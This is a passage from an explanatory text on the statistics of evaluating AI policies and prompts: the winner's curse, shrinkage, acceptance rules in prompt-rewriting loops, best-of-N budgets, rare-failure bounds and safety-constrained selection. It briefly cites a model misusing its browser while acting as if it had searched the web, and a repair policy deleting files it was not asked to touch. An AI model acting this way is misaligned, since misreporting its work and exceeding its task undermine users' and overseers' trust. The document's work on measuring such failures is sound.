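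A team rarely knows $\beta$ in advance. Hyperband, a method for tuning the settings of machine-learning models that Li and colleagues introduced in the 2010s, works without it by running sequential halving several times. Some runs start with many candidates and evaluate each one a little, while others start with few and evaluate each one more. Together, the runs use several times as much evaluation as the best single run, but the team can't get the starting number of candidates badly wrong.

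### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search program scores a population of solutions, keeps the better ones and changes them randomly to produce the next population. When the scores are noisy, it can use additional evaluations to score each solution again or to enlarge the population. In *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988) showed, through analysis and an application to aligning digital images, that scoring more solutions less accurately can make the search more efficient.

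Later analyses found that the answer depends on how the search uses the best solutions it finds. Beyer studied a strategy that keeps only the single best solution in each round and found that, on a simple test function, repeated scoring was better than a larger population. This fits the formula above, since $\kappa_k$ grows very slowly once $k$ is large. Arnold and Beyer then analysed strategies that average many good solutions to produce the next starting point, and found that a larger population was better for these. Averaging cancels many of the random errors in selecting the solutions, so a larger population partly replaces repeated scoring and also explores more possibilities.

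Search by language models usually resembles the first kind. A model proposes changes to a prompt or program, and the system keeps the change that scores best. Hu and Tang ran such loops with small Qwen models, which wrote four new versions of an instruction in each round. With 16 test items, the winner's true advantage over the other versions was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, according to estimates of reliability.

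The quality of the proposals was a bigger problem. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they would replace. When so few rewrites are improvements, trying more candidates can do harm. Suppose every rewrite is 2 points worse than the current instruction, and the measured differences have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single rewrite appears better 34% of the time, the best of four appears better 82% of the time, and the best of 16 almost always does. A system that accepts any apparent improvement would get steadily worse. If each rewrite were tested on 16 times as many items, the best of four would appear better only 20% of the time.

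The remedy is to require a larger lead when proposals are usually bad or the test is small. For independent normal errors, the required lead is $d\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$, the same threshold as in the A/B tests. If rewrites are 5 points worse on average ($d = 0.05$) with a spread of 3 points ($\tau = 0.03$), and a comparison on one item has a variance of $\sigma^2 = 0.05$, a rewrite needs a lead of 17 points on $n = 16$ items but only 1.1 points on 256.

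Hu and Tang's experiments only partly support using larger tests. Increasing the number of items from 16 to 256 led to larger true gains on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Their stricter acceptance rules also did no better over whole runs than accepting any apparent improvement. Every run used four rewrites per round, so the experiments can't show whether more rewrites would have been a better use of the budget.

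Several systems already evaluate in stages. GEPA, which optimizes prompts, scores each proposal on a small batch before running it on the full validation set. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, tests new versions on progressively larger sets of tasks.

### Sharing responses among prompts

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user gets the response with the highest score. A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring it again adds no information and the whole budget goes to new candidates. When there are several prompts, that budget still has to be divided among them.

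If one prompt's rewards have a spread of 1 and another's have a spread of 3, additional responses help the second more. Splitting 40 responses equally gives a combined expected lead of 7.47 over the average rewards, and giving 10 to the first prompt and 30 to the second raises it to 7.67. The gain is small because $\kappa_k$ changes little between 20 and 30 responses.

Raman, Asi and Kale (2026), in *AdaBoN*, turn this into a method for prompts whose reward distributions are unknown:

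1. Generate the same number of responses for every prompt and score them.
2. Estimate each prompt's reward distribution by placing a small bell curve on every observed reward and adding the curves together.
3. Simulate further responses from this estimate to calculate how much each additional one would raise the highest reward.
4. Give the next response to the prompt with the largest expected increase, and repeat until the budget runs out.

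Each additional response to a prompt is worth no more than the previous one, so the greedy choice in step 4 would be optimal if the estimated distributions were correct. The method needs only two rounds of generation because it can plan the whole second round in advance.

Raman and colleagues illustrate the benefit of shifting responses to unsolved prompts with an example of two prompts, one that a response solves 95% of the time and another that it solves 5% of the time. Giving each prompt 25 responses solves 1.72 prompts on average. If each prompt gets 10 responses first and any unsolved prompt then gets the remaining 30, the average rises to 1.87.

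Real prompts differ less. The main experiments used batches of five prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of user instructions, with an average of 120 responses per prompt. The method used 90 of these in the first step, leaving a quarter to allocate. Across 12 combinations of language model and reward model, it achieved a higher total reward than an equal split in 54% to 62% of trials for the median batch, where 50% would mean no advantage. The advantage generally grew with larger batches, which gave the method more chances to move responses to where they were useful.

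Raman and colleagues also report that the method can compete with an equal split that has a 20% larger budget. The win rates support this. With five prompts and ordinary reward distributions, an equal split would need about 18% more responses to reach a win rate of 58%. However, they didn't compare the method with an earlier one by Damani and colleagues, which trains a separate model to predict the value of more responses, because that would have required training 216,000 small networks.

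The method may also work less well for reward models that give only a few distinct scores, because its smooth estimate fits such scores poorly. And it treats every reward as the response's true quality, so it allocates more responses to any prompt where the reward model sometimes gives very high scores, whether or not the responses deserve them.

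## How far can the winning score be trusted?

The highest score overstates the winning candidate's quality on average, even if every evaluation is unbiased, because a candidate is more likely to win when its errors happen to be positive. This is the winner's curse, which Harrison and March described in a 1984 article on surprises after decisions. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the resulting disappointment can be substantial and proposed a correction. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

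### Splitting the lead into quality and luck

Real candidates differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose again that true quality $q$ has mean $\mu_0$ and spread $\tau$, and that each candidate's average score $s$ comes from $n$ evaluations with noise $\sigma$. The noise is independent of quality, so the covariance of $q$ and $s$ is $\tau^2$, while the variance of $s$ is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$. For normal quantities, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance. That slope is the reliability $\rho$:

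$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu_0 + \rho\,(s - \mu_0).$$

This holds for the winner too, because the other candidates' scores add no information about its quality once its own score is known. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is $\kappa_k\tau/\sqrt\rho$ on average. A fraction $\rho$ of it is real, and the rest is luck:

$$\text{expected overstatement} = (1-\rho)\,\frac{\kappa_k\,\tau}{\sqrt\rho}.$$

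The 32 policies from the last section have true success rates that average 60%, with a spread of 5 points. With 125 evaluations each, the reliability is 0.57. The winner scores 73.8% on average but has an average true success rate of 67.8%, so 6.0 points of its lead are luck. With eight policies and 500 evaluations each, the reliability is 0.84, and the winner scores 67.8% on average with a true rate of 66.5%. Testing 32 policies therefore finds a better policy on average, but the winning score overstates its true rate by 6.0 points instead of 1.3.

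The curse is weaker when the true values are far apart, since luck then has less influence on which candidate wins. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some simulated figures in the original paper because of an error in the model, but this pattern remained.

### Shrinkage

The formula for $\mathbb{E}[q \mid s]$ also corrects the winning score. Shrinkage multiplies each score's distance from the mean by $\rho$, so a winning score of 74% among the 32 policies becomes $60 + 0.57 \times 14 \approx 68\%$. The true rate still varies around this estimate with a standard deviation of $\tau\sqrt{1-\rho}$, or 3.3 points.

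The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. A larger pool produces a higher winning score, but a score of 74% means the same in any pool with the same mean, spread and noise. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that selection needs no separate correction if every candidate's quality is a new draw from the assumed distribution. The paper contrasts this with testing a single change many times and using only the tests it passed. The estimate then needs a further correction because all those tests have the same true effect.

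In practice the team must estimate the mean and spread, and any errors in those estimates carry over to the shrunk scores. Mudd and colleagues tested shrinkage on 167 online experiments at Meta that had been replicated. Shrinkage that assumed one spread for all experiments reduced the average error by 12% compared with the raw results. A version that allowed a different spread for each experiment, and so shrank unusually large effects less, reduced it by 21%.

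If all candidates have equal noise and the same prior mean and spread, shrinkage applies the same increasing function to every score, so it never changes their order. It changes what the team should report about the winner but not which candidate the team should deploy.

Shrinking the scores can change their order when some are noisier than others. Suppose one policy scores 75% on 50 evaluations and another scores 72% on 500, with the same mean and spread as before. Their reliabilities are 0.34 and 0.84, so their scores shrink to 65% and 70%, which makes the second policy the better choice.

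Different prior expectations can also change how policies rank. Suppose one training method produces policies that average 50% and another produces policies that average 60%. After 125 evaluations, a score of 70% from the first method shrinks to 61%, while a score of 69% from the second shrinks only to 65%.

### A loop that keeps what scores better

Hu and Tang studied what happens when a system makes such choices repeatedly. In their prompt-rewriting loops, the model usually rewrote its own instruction after seeing four of its mistakes. The loop scored the four new versions on a selection set of $n$ items and adopted the highest scorer if it beat the current instruction. It used the same selection set in every round. They also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items.

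The four versions share part of their error because the loop compares them all with the same current instruction. If that instruction scored low by chance on the selection set, every version appears to improve on it. This shared error affects whether the loop adopts the highest-scoring version, but not which version scores highest.

Suppose the true gains have mean $-d$ and spread $\tau$. Let $e^2$ be the variance of each version's own error and $c^2$ the variance of the shared error. If version $k$ has a measured gain of $g_k$, and the $K$ versions have an average gain of $\bar g$, the expected true gain of version $k$ is

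$$-d + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+e^2}\,(g_k - \bar g) + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+e^2+Kc^2}\,(\bar g + d).$$

The middle term is the version's lead over the others, shrunk for its own noise. The last term uses the average of the whole batch, which the formula shrinks more because the shared error doesn't cancel in that average. To maximize the expected gain of a single round, the loop should adopt the version with the highest expected gain if that gain is positive. Without shared error, this rule reduces to the required lead in the last section.

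Suppose rewrites are 5 points worse on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Suppose also that, on 16 items, the error in the current instruction's score and the error in each rewrite's score both have a standard deviation of 5.6 points. If one of four rewrites gains 12.5 points and the other three gain nothing, the best rewrite's expected true gain is 2.7 points, so the loop should adopt it. If all four gain 12.5 points, the expected true gain is −0.8 points and the loop should keep the current instruction, because an unluckily low score for that instruction is a better explanation than four good rewrites.

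Accepting only apparent improvements makes the overstatement worse when most proposals are bad. Suppose a rewrite is truly 5 points worse and its measured gain has a standard error of 5 points. It appears better 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured gain averages 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points above its true gain of −5.

### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang's first experiments used only three runs per setting. They also showed the model mistakes from the selection set, so a larger set gave the model more to learn from as well as improving the measurement. For the main study, they drew the mistakes from a separate pool, used eight random seeds per setting and new held-out items, and wrote down five hypotheses before the first run. They disclose that they wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 had finished.

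The tasks were TREC, GSM8K and Banking77, which asks for the intent of a bank customer's message. These are the average results, in percentage points, for loops that accepted any apparent improvement:

| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Excess of final score, 16 items | Excess of final score, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
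| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The true gain is the improvement over the starting instruction on the held-out items. The excess is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy. It was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction in excess from the larger set was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.058$). On Banking77 with 16 items, accuracy on the selection set rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

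The larger gains on TREC with 256 items required 16 times as many evaluations. On GSM8K the difference of 1.6 points was well within the noise, and the larger set did better on only four of eight seeds. No acceptance rule at any size gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K, so there were few good rewrites to find even with better measurement.

Most rewrites after the first round failed to improve on the current instruction. Their average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points, depending on the model and task. Testing on more items didn't reduce the share of adopted changes that were harmful. Across the four settings in the table, 28% of the 69 changes adopted with 16 items lowered held-out accuracy, compared with 33% of the 150 adopted with 256 items. But the share that lowered it by at least 1.8 points, roughly the standard error of the measurement, fell from 19% to 11%.

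### Why stricter acceptance did not help

Hu and Tang compared the simple loop with three stricter rules. The first adopted the best version only if it was significantly better at the 5% level. The second was the Bayes rule above, with values for $d$ and $\tau$ from pilot runs, and it also required the measured gain to be positive. The third, select-then-confirm, chose a version on half of the selection set and adopted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half.

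Over whole runs with 16 items, the Bayes rule finished an average of 2.1 points below the simple loop (95% interval for the difference, −4.3 to 0.1) and was significantly worse on GSM8K. Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below the simple loop. That difference was within the noise overall, but the method was significantly worse for the 7B model on TREC. The significance test adopted only three changes in 16 runs on TREC and lost most of the available gain there, finishing 7.4 and 12.3 points below the simple loop.

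The same kinds of rule did help with isolated decisions on new items. In an exploratory test with 16 items, the simple rule's decisions lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average. The Bayes rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it adopted a change in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the simple rule. About half of the changes the Bayes rule adopted were still harmful.

Reusing the selection set may explain the difference. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but scored 75% on the selection set, partly by luck. Its lucky answers remain in every later comparison. A new version with a true accuracy of 65% and independent errors would score 65% on average and lose by 10 points. The loop would reject a real improvement, but it would also reject many bad rewrites that might have beaten a score of 60%. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. The effect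 is weaker if the new version gives many of the same answers, because it also gets some of the lucky ones.

The excess in the selection score grew over the rounds, but more and more slowly. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20, relative to the starting instruction's own excess. The score overstated the gain from changes adopted in the first round by 9.1 points, close to the model's 9.0. It overstated the gain from changes adopted after an earlier one by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the model for new items. This is consistent with lock-in, though Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

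Drawing a new selection set in every round removes the accumulated luck, but it also removes the protection that luck gives against bad rewrites. In one exploratory setting on TREC with 64 items and three seeds, loops with new sets adopted twice as many changes as loops that reused one set, but gained 14.4 points compared with 21.3. Loops with new sets also had fewer usable rewrites per round, so this is weak evidence against new sets.

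### Testing each change with PACE

Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, presents the case for stricter acceptance. A loop that tests hundreds of changes and keeps every apparent improvement resembles a researcher who tests many hypotheses and reports whichever look significant. PACE therefore requires stronger evidence for each change, using a test based on betting:

1. Start with a wealth of 1, and run the current and new versions on the same item.
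2. If both are right or both are wrong, go to the next item.
3. If only the new version is right, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the current one is right, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Adopt the new version as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the items run out first.

If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds however often the loop checks the wealth, so the loop can stop early when the evidence is clear. But reaching 20 requires eight wins without a loss, which a set of 16 items rarely provides.

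Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen models with 40 selection items. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it brought a large gain. Loops that accepted any apparent improvement made three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these failed to raise accuracy on 120 new items. PACE made only the one useful change. Final accuracy was the same for the 1.5B model and higher with PACE for the 3B model, but the difference was within the variation between seeds.

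In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly. The simple loop made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% brought no improvement, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made less than one change per run and stayed at the starting accuracy. A paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring some evidence before accepting a change. Still, PACE's early stopping reduced the number of evaluations by about 18% compared with the simple loop.

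A cautious rule suits Shawn's experiments, which had either one large improvement to find or none. Hu and Tang's loops had several moderate improvements available on TREC, and their cautious rules missed many of them. When Shawn made the harmful instruction milder, so that removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average and the simple loop gained 18. The simple loop also made far more changes in Shawn's second experiment than in Hu and Tang's runs, where it averaged about two per run with 16 items. One likely reason is that Hu and Tang's models decoded greedily and each instruction kept one fixed score, whereas when answers are sampled randomly, a new version can get another chance to win by luck in every round.

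PACE's guarantee applies to each change separately. In a run with 200 useless proposals, a 5% error rate would still allow up to ten false acceptances on average. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee holds only if the version is fixed in advance and tested on new items. Picking the best of four versions before the test breaks the first condition, and reusing the selection set breaks the second.

### What prompt optimizers show as progress

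Hu and Tang also measured two published prompt optimizers. GEPA has a language model revise instructions after seeing failures, and returns the version with the highest score on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. MIPROv2 generates a list of instructions in advance and searches it. Both optimized instructions for a current small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with five seeds per setting. The gains are again in percentage points:

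| Optimizer and task | Measured gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Measured gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, the measured gain was always too high, and in two cases the optimizer returned a worse instruction than the one it started with. The optimizers use these measured scores to make their choices. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so the table doesn't show that they are inflated.

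The size of the validation set hardly affected GEPA's true gains, because every GEPA run in the table had the same budget of 1,000 evaluations. With 16 items per test, GEPA could make about ten times as many revisions as with 256, which roughly made up for the noisier choices. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same list of instructions with either set, so the larger set improved only the measurement. It used 16 times as many evaluations and doubled MIPROv2's true gain on TREC.

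The overstatement is most misleading when little real progress remains to be made. When GEPA started from a strong program it had found earlier, the gain measured on 16 validation items was 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the true gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

### Correcting the final report with SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, leave the search unchanged and correct the number that a team reports afterwards. Their method, SIREN, starts with a fixed shortlist of candidates from the search and a separate pool of items:

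1. Split the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on the first half, and convert the scores into weights that are larger for better candidates.
3. Average the candidates' scores on the second half using these weights.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

SIREN estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing from the shortlist performs, rather than how good one winner is. Its confidence intervals account for the fact that different items would have led to different weights.

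However, the weights in the main experiments were nearly equal. They were proportional to $e^s$, where the score $s$ lies between 0 and 1. If one candidate scores 40% and nine score 30%, the best one gets a weight of only 10.9%, and SIREN's estimate is about 31%. This estimate is right for a team that picks a candidate at random with these weights, but much too low for a team that deploys the best one.

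On mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the winner's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate averaged within 0.2 points of it. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference value uses SIREN's own weights, so the other methods' differences from it can reflect both estimation error and a difference in what is being estimated. A team that deploys a single candidate can choose it on one half of the pool and measure it on the other, which gives an unbiased estimate of that candidate's accuracy.

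### Dividing the budget between choosing and confirming

Confirming the winner on new items doesn't improve a choice the team has already made. A team that must deploy something and doesn't need to know how good it is should spend the whole budget on choosing. If the team also needs an accurate estimate of the winner's score, it has to set aside some evaluations for new items.

Suppose the team with 32 policies can run 4,000 evaluations and reserves some of them to measure the winner on new items. The remaining evaluations are split equally among the policies:

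| Evaluations reserved | Evaluations of each policy when choosing | Winner's expected true success rate | Standard error of the confirmation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 67.8% | – |
| 400 | 112.5 | 67.6% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 67.3% | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 62.5 | 66.5% | 1.1 |

Reserving a tenth of the budget to confirm the winner's score lowers the expected success rate by only about 0.2 points, because the winner's quality changes slowly with the number of evaluations. Without a confirmation, the shrunk score has an error of 3.3 points, even when the team knows the mean and spread. Averaging the shrunk score with the result of a 400-run confirmation, each weighted by its precision, reduces the error to about 1.9 points.

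Hu and Tang tested a similar check on their loops. They scored the starting instruction and the instruction in use after 19 rounds on 64 items that had never influenced a choice. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items nominally uses for selection. The loop's own estimate of its gain was 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. Scoring on the 64 new items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points.

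An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in these runs. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 230 items. A small confirmation set can therefore correct the average over many runs but can't show whether a single run made modest progress.

Shrinkage is less reliable in such loops. Shrinking every adopted version's lead according to the loop's own estimate of reliability reduced the average bias to 0.7 points without any new evaluations. But the typical error was still 10.7 points, no better than with 16 new items. With the simple acceptance rule, the bias ranged from −8.5 to 5.8 points depending on the model and task. One reason is that shrinking a version's lead over the others in its batch doesn't correct an error that the whole batch shares.

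New items give an unbiased score only as long as they don't influence a choice. If the team measures four finalists on the confirmation set and reports the highest score, the winner's curse inflates that score too, though by less. If the team sees a disappointing result, resumes the search and reuses the same items, those items become part of the selection set.

New items also can't correct an evaluator that makes the same mistake on them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this for decisions evaluated with predicted outcomes. It gives examples in which the predicted gains are arbitrarily large but don't exist, even with separate data for choosing and evaluating.

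## What changes when failures are rare or runs are costly?

A policy that repairs software can also do harm, such as by deleting files it wasn't asked to touch. If it does this in 1 run out of 1,000, then 500 evaluations will show no deletions 61% of the time. A policy that deletes files twice as often will still show none 37% of the time. So 500 evaluations are enough to measure success rates to within about 2 points, but they reveal very little about a failure this rare.

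When the failure rate $p$ is small, the variance $p(1-p)$ is close to $p$, so the standard error over $n$ runs is about $\sqrt{p/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$, which depends only on the expected number of failures, $np$. A relative standard error of 20% requires about 25 failures, which takes about 2,500 runs if the policy fails once in 100 runs and 25,000 if it fails once in 1,000.

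When failures are rare, the policies that fail more often have more variable scores, so Neyman allocation gives them more runs. A team that wants to estimate every failure rate with the same relative precision must instead give the most runs to the safest policies.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy completes $n$ independent runs without a failure. The chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, and the upper 95% bound on $p$ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

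$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 500 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the upper bound after $n$ runs rises to about $4.7/n$, so the team needs about 4,700 runs instead. Even a policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

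*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that medical researchers have discussed the rule since 1975 and that drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises readers of a study that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, since zero recorded failures mean little if the evaluator misses failures when they occur.

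The runs also have to be independent, so repeating the same items is a poor way to look for failures that depend on the item. Running 30 faults 100 times each gives 3,000 runs, but if some faults always trigger a deletion and the rest never do, the team has tested only 30 cases. The bound on the share of dangerous faults is then 3/30, or 10%.

### Telling 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000

The earlier formula for comparing two policies also works here. The variances of the two scores add up to about 0.003, and the gap is 0.001, so a 95% chance of choosing the safer policy requires

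$$n = \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.002995}{0.001^2} \approx 8{,}100$$

runs of each. A significant difference at the 5% level, with 80% power, takes about 23,500 runs of each. The corresponding numbers for success rates of 60% and 65% were 506 and 1,470.

With 8,100 runs each, the two policies fail about 8 and 16 times. Distinguishing any small failure rate $p$ from $2p$ takes about the same number of failures, so each policy needs roughly $8.1/p$ runs. For rates of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000, that is about 81,000 runs per policy.

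### Ten attempts at an expensive test

Some tests are too expensive to run even a hundred times. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's May report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

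When one checkpoint succeeds on 3 of 10 attempts and another on 6 of 10, the exact 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the checkpoints were equally capable, all 167,960 ways to place the nine successes among the 20 attempts would be equally likely. In 62,120 of them, one checkpoint has at least six of the successes, so the p-value is 0.37, which is very weak evidence of a difference.

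But if every success rate was equally likely before the test, the newer checkpoint has about a 90% chance of being more capable. It also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint never finished it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value for this comparison is 0.21.

If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the team would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint for 80% power, or up to 8 billion tokens in total. A graded score can provide more information per attempt. AISI also counts completed steps, and the April checkpoint averaged 22 of 32. Two checkpoints that both fail may differ clearly in how many steps they complete. But a team that cares only about complete attacks has to assume that partial progress predicts them.

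### The most capable policy below a limit

A team often wants the most capable policy whose failure rate is below some limit. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) studies this problem for cases where capability and safety have separate tests, as when a drug company measures potency in one experiment and toxicity in another.

The team can rule out a policy by showing either that it exceeds the limit or that a safe policy is more capable, whichever is easier. The team must show that the policy it chooses is both below the limit and more capable than every other safe policy. As before, the difficulty of each test is the variance divided by a squared distance, which is now the distance to the limit when testing safety and the gap in capability when comparing policies.

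Suppose the limit is 1%. The table uses a variance of 0.23 for the capability tests and 0.0099 for the safety tests, which is the variance at the limit. B is the right choice.

| Policy | Success rate | Failure rate | Difficulty by capability | Difficulty by safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 3% | impossible | **25** |
| B | 66% | 0.2% | **144** | **155** |
| C | 62% | 0.8% | **144** | impossible |
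| D | 65% | 5% | 2,300 | **6** |
| E | 40% | 1.1% | **3** | 9,900 |

The team needs only the tests in bold, and their difficulties add up to 477. Cai and Kandasamy prove that, for normal noise, the expected number of tests is at least a sum of this kind multiplied by a factor that depends on the required confidence. Testing every policy against the limit first and then comparing the safe ones would raise the sum to about 12,850, mostly because E is very close to the limit. Finding the most capable policy first and then checking its safety would raise it to about 5,070, because B and D are nearly tied.

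OCBA would concentrate runs on policies nearly tied for first place. With a limit, the team must also concentrate runs on policies close to the limit, but only if they are capable enough to win. E gets almost no safety tests. But if B failed in 0.8% of runs instead of 0.2%, its safety test alone would have a difficulty of 2,475 and take most of the budget.

The team doesn't know in advance which test is easier. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) argues that the best it can do is estimate both quantities for each policy until one of them is enough to decide. Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm works like LUCB, but it also tests the safety of the leader and the challenger if their safety is still undecided. It drops any policy that is clearly above the limit or clearly worse than one already shown to be safe. The number of tests approaches the theoretical minimum as the permitted chance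 of error approaches zero.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Cai and Kandasamy use one error level for every mistake, but deploying a dangerous policy is usually much worse than deploying a slightly less capable one. Let $r_i$ be the difficulty of test $i$ and $c_i$ the cost of getting it wrong. The chance of error after $n_i$ runs falls roughly as $e^{-n_i/(2r_i)}$, so the team wants to minimize

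$$\sum_i c_i\,e^{-n_i/(2r_i)}.$$

By the same reasoning as for OCBA, the best split between a safety test and a capability test of equal difficulty $r$ satisfies

$$n_{\text{safety}} - n_{\text{capability}} = 2r\,\ln\frac{c_{\text{safety}}}{c_{\text{capability}}}.$$

Suppose both tests have a difficulty of 150 and the team can make 2,000 runs. If mistakes on the two tests are equally bad, each test gets 1,000 runs. If a safety mistake is 100 times as bad, the formula gives the safety test 1,690 runs and the capability test 310. Exact normal probabilities give a slightly less extreme split of about 1,590 to 410. Because the formula uses the logarithm of how bad each mistake is, a rough estimate is good enough.

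How much evidence a team should require before approving a policy also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 1% and every failure rate was equally likely before testing. After $n$ runs without a failure, the chance that the policy exceeds the limit is $0.99^{n+1}$. If wrongly approving a policy is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the team should approve once this chance is below one half, which takes 68 clean runs. If wrong approval is 100 times as bad, the chance must fall below 1 in 101, which takes 459 clean runs.

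### Sampling where failures are likely

A team can find more failures with the same number of runs by testing more often where failures are likely, then correcting the estimated overall failure rate for the uneven sampling. In stratified sampling, the team divides the prompts into groups with known shares of normal use, measures the failure rate in each group, and averages these rates weighted by those shares.

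Suppose 2% of prompts involve deleting files, and the policy fails on 5% of these but on only 1 in 100,000 of the others. The overall failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. With 10,000 runs on randomly chosen prompts, the standard error is 32% of that rate. Neyman allocation divides the runs in proportion to each group's share of use times its standard deviation, so about 5,800 runs go to the risky prompts and 4,200 to the others. This reduces the standard error to 7% of the failure rate. Random sampling would need about 180,000 runs to do the same.

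That 7% depends on already knowing that the other prompts almost never fail. The 4,200 runs on them will probably show no failures, but by the rule of three, their failure rate could still be as high as 0.07%. Such a rate would add nearly 70% to the overall estimate. A team that has to use the test itself to show that ordinary prompts are safe saves much less.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next response, and used its rate of misbehaviour to predict the rate after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The researchers propose stratified sampling as an extension of this work.

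The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was that the model would misuse its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. More samples would not have fixed this, because most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's responses. The team samples from a different model that produces harmful responses more often, and gives each response $x$ a weight equal to its probability under the tested model, $p(x)$, divided by its probability under the other model, $q(x)$. With $h(x)=1$ for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

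$$\hat p = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the other model does so half the time. In the ideal case, every harmful response has the same weight, 0.0002. Then 500 samples from the other model give a relative standard error of 4.5%, while direct sampling from the tested model would need 5 million samples to match that. Real weights vary widely, so the savings are smaller.

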